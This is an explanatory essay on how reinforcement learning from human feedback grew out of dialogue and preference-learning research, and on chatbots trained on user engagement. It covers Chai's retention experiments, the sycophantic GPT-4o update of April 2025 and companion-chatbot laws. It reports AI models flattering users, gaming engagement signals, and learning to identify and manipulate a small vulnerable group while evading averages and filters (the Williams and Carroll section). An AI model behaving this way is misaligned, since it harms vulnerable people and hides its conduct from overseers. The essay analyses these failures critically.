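Ryan Lowe studied dialogue systems at McGill University before he worked on RLHF. *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017) introduced ADEM, a model trained to predict the scores that people would give to a chatbot's replies. Its predictions matched human judgements much better than BLEU did, and it could also evaluate chatbots that it had not seen in training. Iulian Serban, the first author of the MILABOT paper, was a co-author. Five years later, Lowe co-led the InstructGPT team.

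ADEM was close to a reward model, since it used people's ratings of replies to score new ones. Lowe and colleagues presented it as a way to test chatbots without hiring judges each time, not as a reward for training them. Lowe also worked on InstructGPT, but the InstructGPT paper doesn't cite ADEM, so reference lists can miss what researchers carry from one project to the next.

### Three ways to learn a reward

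| | Sugiyama and colleagues, 2012 | Su and colleagues, 2016 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of judgement | Which of two conversations is better, worked out from 7-point ratings | The caller's yes or no after a call | Which of two clips of 1 to 2 seconds is better |
| Learned reward | A function that puts the pairs in the right order | A Gaussian-process classifier that predicts the caller's answer | The average of three neural networks |
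| Active choice of questions | None | Asks if the predicted chance of success is between 15 and 85 per cent | Asks about the clips on which the networks disagree most |
| Policy | None tested with people | GP-SARSA, with 20 possible actions | Deep reinforcement learning for robots and games |
| Scale | 149,515 pairs from 700 conversations | 454 answers in 2,550 calls | 700 choices per robot task, 5,500 per game |

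Sugiyama's figures come from his later thesis.

Su's system and Christiano's both train the reward model and the policy at the same time, ask people only some of the possible questions, and allow for careless answers. Su's model has a noise term, and Christiano's assumes that a judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time.

The two groups had read some of the same work, so these similarities don't show that Christiano copied Su. Both cite a 2014 robotics paper by Daniel and colleagues, whose system asked people to rate the most informative attempts. Both also cite papers on reinforcement learning from preferences by Cheng, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and Park.

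Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model to the total score of each clip by least squares instead of using comparisons. They don't mention the parallel, but El Asri had fitted rewards to the scores of conversations in much the same way. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

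### Would dialogue researchers have got there anyway?

By the end of 2016, dialogue researchers had learned one reward from callers' judgments and another from pairs of conversations. They had also used policy gradients to train networks that write whole replies. Nobody had combined all of these methods, but researchers soon combined some of them. In 2017 the MILABOT group trained a policy against a model of users' ratings, and by 2019 Yi and colleagues were learning rewards from people to improve chatbots.

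Ziegler and colleagues also name as concurrent work a 2019 paper by Böhm and colleagues, who also learned a reward for summaries from human judgements and trained a policy on it. Two groups did this in the same year, which suggests that the methods were ready to be combined. But both papers came two years after Christiano's, so they can't show what would have happened without it.

The strongest evidence on the other side is what dialogue researchers wrote about asking people for judgements. Su and colleagues dismissed comparisons between dialogues as costly. As late as July 2019, Jaques and colleagues wrote that asking people to indicate their preferences explicitly, such as by pressing a button, "does not scale".

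Whether comparisons are too expensive depends on what people have to compare. Akrour had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons with less than 10 times the human effort. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per pair of clips. The group estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari game cost about $25.

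Reading two whole conversations takes far longer than watching two short clips, so Su's objection was reasonable for phone calls. Ziegler and Ouyang avoided the problem by having people compare single pieces of text. Dialogue researchers could have done the same, and in the MILABOT project they had already paid crowd workers to rate single replies.

Ziegler and colleagues also trained two models to continue stories cheerfully, one using a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews and the other using 5,000 human comparisons. People preferred the second model's text 77 per cent of the time. This is only indirect evidence about Jaques's rewards, which were based on users' reactions rather than the model's own text, but it suggests that a few thousand explicit judgements can be worth collecting.

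Some earlier dialogue systems also had smaller action sets than RLHF policies do. Su's policy had 20 actions and MILABOT's chose among ready-made replies, whereas an RLHF policy generates its replies word by word. But this difference can't have been decisive, because Li and colleagues had trained a network to generate its own replies in 2016, and Jaques's chatbots chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000.

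The quality of the language model was probably a bigger obstacle. The MILABOT group had almost 200,000 labels, more than three times as many as Ziegler's largest set of 60,000, so a shortage of human judgements doesn't explain why it didn't develop RLHF first. Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, and describe their work as combining advances in pretraining with learning from human preferences. Their team included Christiano and Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper.

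The evidence therefore suggests that RLHF descends from research on preferences in robotics and games, and that the penalty came through work on chatbots. Dialogue researchers could plausibly have combined the parts once they had strong language models, but they would also have had to change their minds about paying for explicit judgements.

### What RLHF left out

Ziegler and colleagues argued that dialogue was particularly suited to learning from people, because it is hard to define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part. But they tested their method only on continuing stories and summarising text. Only 8.4 per cent of the prompts in a sample of Ouyang's data were classed as chat.

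InstructGPT's training also ended each episode after a single reply. The telephone agents learned from the outcomes of whole calls, but a policy trained on single replies is rewarded for a question that helps several turns later only if the judge recognises its value immediately.

Callers to Su's restaurant guide judged their own calls, but Ouyang's contractors judged replies to other people's requests and had to guess what those people wanted. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may not read a prompt as its writer meant it.

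"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" mentions that a company using the model might want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which isn't necessarily what those people want. The contractors who labelled the training data couldn't take this into account because they didn't know where a reply would appear.

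## Language-model chatbots trained on their users' reactions (2023–2026)

A company that runs its own chatbot can label each reply by whether the user answers, leaves or asks for a different reply, instead of using contractors to judge it. From 2023, companies used such labels to train language models far stronger than those the MILABOT group or Jaques had worked with.

### How Chai turned chats into labels

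Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. By 2023 it had millions of daily users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) aimed to increase retention, the share of new users who still use the app some days later. They followed the three steps of InstructGPT but did not use contractors, because contractors are expensive and, they argued, would find it hard to rank replies by how engaging they are.

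Their chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They trained it further on novels, because standard collections of dialogue had made it bland. The reward model was GPT-2, which Ziegler's group had also used, in sizes from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. It reads the recent conversation and one reply, then predicts the probability that the reply was engaging. The group tried three ways of labelling a reply as engaging:

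- *Continuation*: the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K set to 2, a chat with ten replies supplies eight labels of 1 and two of 0.
- *No retry*: the user didn't press the button that asks the chatbot for another version of the reply.
- *Stars*: the user gave it a good rating from one to four stars. The app asked for a rating on 5 per cent of replies.

For each user message, GPT-J writes four replies and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. Users' reactions train only the reward model, and GPT-J's parameters stay the same. Irvine and colleagues describe the method as a first step towards PPO. It works much like XiaoIce's ranker, except that Chai's reward model learned from whether chats continued rather than from hired judges' predictions of whether they would.

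Picking the best of four replies limits the damage a bad reward model can do, much as the penalty on drift did for Jaques's chatbots. GPT-J writes all four replies, so the selection can make any reply at most four times as likely as it would be from GPT-J alone. If GPT-J has a one in 10,000 chance of writing a nonsensical reply that the reward model overrates, the user has at most a one in 2,500 chance of seeing it.

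### Chat length and return visits

The group tested each version on live users against GPT-J without a reward model. Most tests tracked conversation length, Chai's equivalent of XiaoIce's turns per session, for about twelve hours. More detailed tests followed new users for thirty days, with at least 10,000 people in each test group. The table shows the thirty-day changes.

| The reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users returning on day 30 |
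|---|---|---|---|
| The chat continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The margin of error on the last column is about 4.5 points.

In Chai's test, conversation length was a poor guide to whether users came back. The reward model that lengthened chats most increased retention least, and the one that barely lengthened them increased it twice as much. This table therefore doesn't support the claim in Irvine and colleagues' abstract that longer conversations translate into higher retention. Adding continuation to the no-retry label may not have improved retention, since the difference between 24.7 and 30.3 is within the margins of error. XiaoIce's developers tracked both conversation length and active users but didn't show how well one predicted the other.

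The reason for the difference is unclear. All three reward models reduced retries by about the same amount, so fewer retries can't explain why the no-retry model kept more users. A flaw in the continuation label may explain it. A chatbot's "good night" is nearly always one of the last replies in a chat, so it would nearly always be labelled 0, however pleasant it was. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to prefer replies that keep a departing user talking, as XiaoIce did with the user who said he was going to bed. Such replies lengthen the session but don't give the user a reason to return. The no-retry label doesn't have this problem, because users rarely ask for a different "good night".

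Star ratings were the least useful labels for lengthening chats. Users gave four stars to 84 per cent of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars raised conversation length by only 1.2 per cent, which could be due to chance. Models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars raised it by 9 to 10 per cent. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones. They reported the effect of star ratings only on conversation length, so the results don't show whether a reward based on approval would have kept more users.

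A tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the size of the reward model added 5. With 24 million labelled replies, the gain was about 50 per cent and still rising. For comparison, InstructGPT's contractors had ranked replies to 33,000 prompts. A company with millions of users therefore has an advantage that a competitor can't easily match by using a bigger model.

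Irvine and colleagues report retention only as a relative change, so if 10 in 100 new users normally come back on day 30, a gain of 30 per cent means 13. The short tests may also overstate the method's effect. A small GPT-2 trained on the "both" label raised conversation length by 28 and 37 per cent in two short tests, compared with 17 per cent over thirty days, although the tests ran at different times and with different users. The paper also has placeholders where some results should be. The improvements are large enough that the method probably made people talk to the chatbots more and come back more often, but the group did not test whether the extra time was good for them.

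### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI, with far more users than Chai, had trained ChatGPT mainly on other reward signals. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. By that Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

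OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' votes probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

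An example with invented numbers shows how adding one signal can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering reply overtakes the frank one when the thumbs signal passes one third of the weight, so a developer who raises that weight gradually might see little wrong until then.

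OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It reports no test of the update without the thumbs signal, which would be needed to separate that signal's effect from those of the other changes. The signal is also unlikely to be the full explanation. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, says that Sam Altman, the chief executive, started receiving strange emails in March, a month before the update. The senders described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had.

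Users vote right after a reply, when they often can't tell whether it was correct, and no weighting of the votes fixes this. The programmers who checked medical software with Copilot accepted nearly all its assessments, many of them wrong, and would presumably have given the wrong ones a thumbs-up too.

### Why the tests didn't stop the launch

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

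The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test, whatever else has changed. Ultes's simulations had the same problem, because one estimator both supplied the reward and measured the result. Only the expert testers' assessment didn't depend on users' approval or on tests that ignored sycophancy.

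The New York Times gives more weight to how often people returned. It interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled it when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder's summary of the investigation says that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

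The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI itself lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure. They also suggest that the company used approval and engagement at different stages. The thumbs signal, which measures approval, went into the reward, while return rates, which measure engagement, counted in the decision to launch. Neither account shows that OpenAI trained the model directly on return visits, but a company that releases whichever version brings more people back still selects for engagement, as XiaoIce's team did with turns per session.

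In this case, return visits favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days, although they had seemed a better measure than conversation length. The count of return visits is the same whether people come back because the chatbot solved a problem or because it agrees with everything they say.

The Decoder, citing the Times investigation, also reports that nine people were hospitalised and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after discussions with the chatbot. These cases can't show what the April update did, because it was live for only a few days and Altman's first emails came earlier. It is also hard to tell from individual cases how much a chatbot contributed to a crisis that had other causes. But the cases do show why a small drop in the quality of advice can matter more than an average rating suggests, since some of the people asking are in serious trouble.

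### When only a few users can be manipulated

An average can also hide behaviour towards a small group that looks deliberate. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested this five months before the GPT-4o update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings resembling practical chatbot uses. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning good feedback, including manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

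The other 98 per cent of users don't protect the vulnerable 2 per cent, even though a manipulative chatbot would annoy most people. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest reply scores 0.5 with any user, while a manipulative one scores 1 with a vulnerable user and −1 with anyone else. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart then scores highest by manipulating only the vulnerable users.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
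|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.50 |
| Manipulative with everyone | −0.96 |
| Manipulative only with the vulnerable 2 per cent | 0.51 |

Training raises the reward in each kind of conversation separately, so a model that can tell users apart does best by treating them differently. Without that ability, it does best by being honest. ELVIS had 18 states, none of which described the caller's personality, so it could not treat a lonely caller differently. A large language model, by contrast, infers a great deal about a person from a few messages.

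The third row of the table also shows how hard this is to detect. The average reward rises by 0.01, which an A/B test would miss or count as a small improvement. A reviewer who reads 20 random conversations has a two-in-three chance of seeing none that involve a vulnerable user. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's flattery within two days because the model flattered users in general. A model that flattered only one person in fifty would have been much harder to notice.

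Williams and Carroll tried two remedies: continued safety training, and a second language model that filters out problematic replies during training. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. Targeted behaviour is hard to filter because the filter has to assess the user as well as the reply. "Trust yourself, you don't need their advice" may be harmless to most people but harmful to someone who has just stopped taking their medication.

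The experiment used simulated users, so the problem with simulated callers applies here too. It shows what happens if some users reward manipulation, but not how many real users do, or how strongly. The GPT-4o episode partly fills this gap, because the votes came from real people and OpenAI thinks they favoured agreeable replies. But it provides no evidence that a deployed chatbot has learned to single out susceptible users.

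Some reactions are probably safer to train on than others. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and in Chai's tests a label based on a kind of complaint, use of the retry button, gave the best retention. A developer could therefore use complaints to find bad replies and ignore praise. This might weaken the incentive to flatter, since training would no longer reward replies for delighting users. It would not remove the incentive, because people also complain when a chatbot contradicts them.

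### What the companies say they optimise

In a 2023 paper from Chai, Irvine and colleagues wrote that the critical property to optimise in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is, and that companies will often want to maximise retention.

After the rollback, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In a longer account a few days later, it promised to add tests for sycophancy before each launch and to block a launch over problems with behaviour or personality even when the A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

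Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate vote if people come to regret bad advice, but the end of GPT-4o suggests that it may not rule out sycophancy. OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for retiring the model, and Fortune (2026) reported a revolt by its remaining users, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. About 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated at 100,000 people. Their protests had already saved the model once. These people had used it for months and said they were satisfied. They are a tiny, self-selected group, and some may simply have found it useful. But if a company had asked them about their long-term satisfaction, they would have told it to keep the model.

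By September 2026 OpenAI was also offering ChatGPT for Teens, which it describes as "promoting healthy use". According to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*, the company automatically places users in it if they say they are between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI has stated these intentions but has not published the reward signals or weights behind them, so outsiders can't check whether return rates still influence which models it releases.

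### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what chatbots do and how long people use them, and rarely the objectives companies train them on. The table lists four sets of rules and their provisions related to engagement.

| Rule | In force | Limits on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI Companion Models law | 5 November 2025 | A reminder at least every three hours that the companion is an AI |
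| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A reminder every three hours to take a break, for users known to be minors |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | A ban on making dependence a goal; a reminder every two hours; no obstructing users who want to leave |
| California's SB 1119 | Mostly from 1 July 2027 | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day for children; measures against flattery and urging them to return |

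New York's law covers products that present themselves as a friend, partner, coach or similar and are built for long-term conversation. Besides the reminders, Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws* lists a duty to recognise signs of suicide or severe distress and direct the user to help, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. These duties do not affect how a company computes its reward.

An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards and encouraging more engagement, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law dropped this requirement but kept the disclosures and suicide protocols. From 2027 operators must also file annual reports, which cover crisis referrals and safety protocols but not how the chatbot was trained, according to Mondaq's *California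 Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026).

China's rules come closest to regulating the training objective. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that five government agencies issued them and that they apply to services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots and work assistants are exempt if they don't do this. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, Article 10 forbids providers to make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction or dependence. Article 8 bans catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships, which covers some of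 what OpenAI calls sycophancy.

Article 10 regulates goals, which companies can easily redescribe. A company that trained on conversation length, as Chai did with its continuation label, could say that its goal was entertainment and that it never aimed at dependence. The rules don't explicitly bar providers from optimising rewards, conversation length or return rates. However, providers with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must submit a safety assessment that covers how long people use the service, so a regulator could see the result of such training however the company described its aim.

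Two other articles would directly affect training or behaviour. Under Article 16, a provider needs a user's separate consent before it trains a model on chat data that counts as sensitive personal information. People tell companion chatbots about their health and relationships, so this could remove much of the material that Chai used, except from users who agreed. Under Article 19, a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, including by typing a keyword, and must not continue the conversation to keep them there. XiaoIce raised a new topic when someone said good night, which could break this rule if "good night" counts as a request to leave.

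The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan in serious cases and 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much bigger threat to a large company.

California's second law, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents allege in court that the chatbot helped him plan his death, Biometric Update reports. The governor signed the law on 10 September 2026, and OpenAI supports it. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or treat everyone as a child. They also expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because its definition depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it.

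The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists behaviours towards children that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some closely match the problems described above: disproportionate praise or flattery, discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. The law doesn't specify which measures to use. An operator could add a penalty for flattery to the reward, filter replies, or change the chatbot's standing instructions, as OpenAI did that Sunday night. It could also keep training on return visits, as long as the measures worked well enough to count as reasonable.

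The law also lets operators use a child's personal information from the chatbot only for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining a service the child asked for, keeping users safe and complying with the law. Training a reward model on children's reactions isn't one of the listed purposes. Courts would have to decide whether it counts as maintaining the service, though a company might avoid the question by removing whatever identifies the child.

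Operators that admit children will have to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. OpenAI wrote that it hadn't announced the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and a company with the same expectation might decide that it didn't need an assessment. Independent audits start later, by 1 January 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, and children who suffer actual harm can sue.
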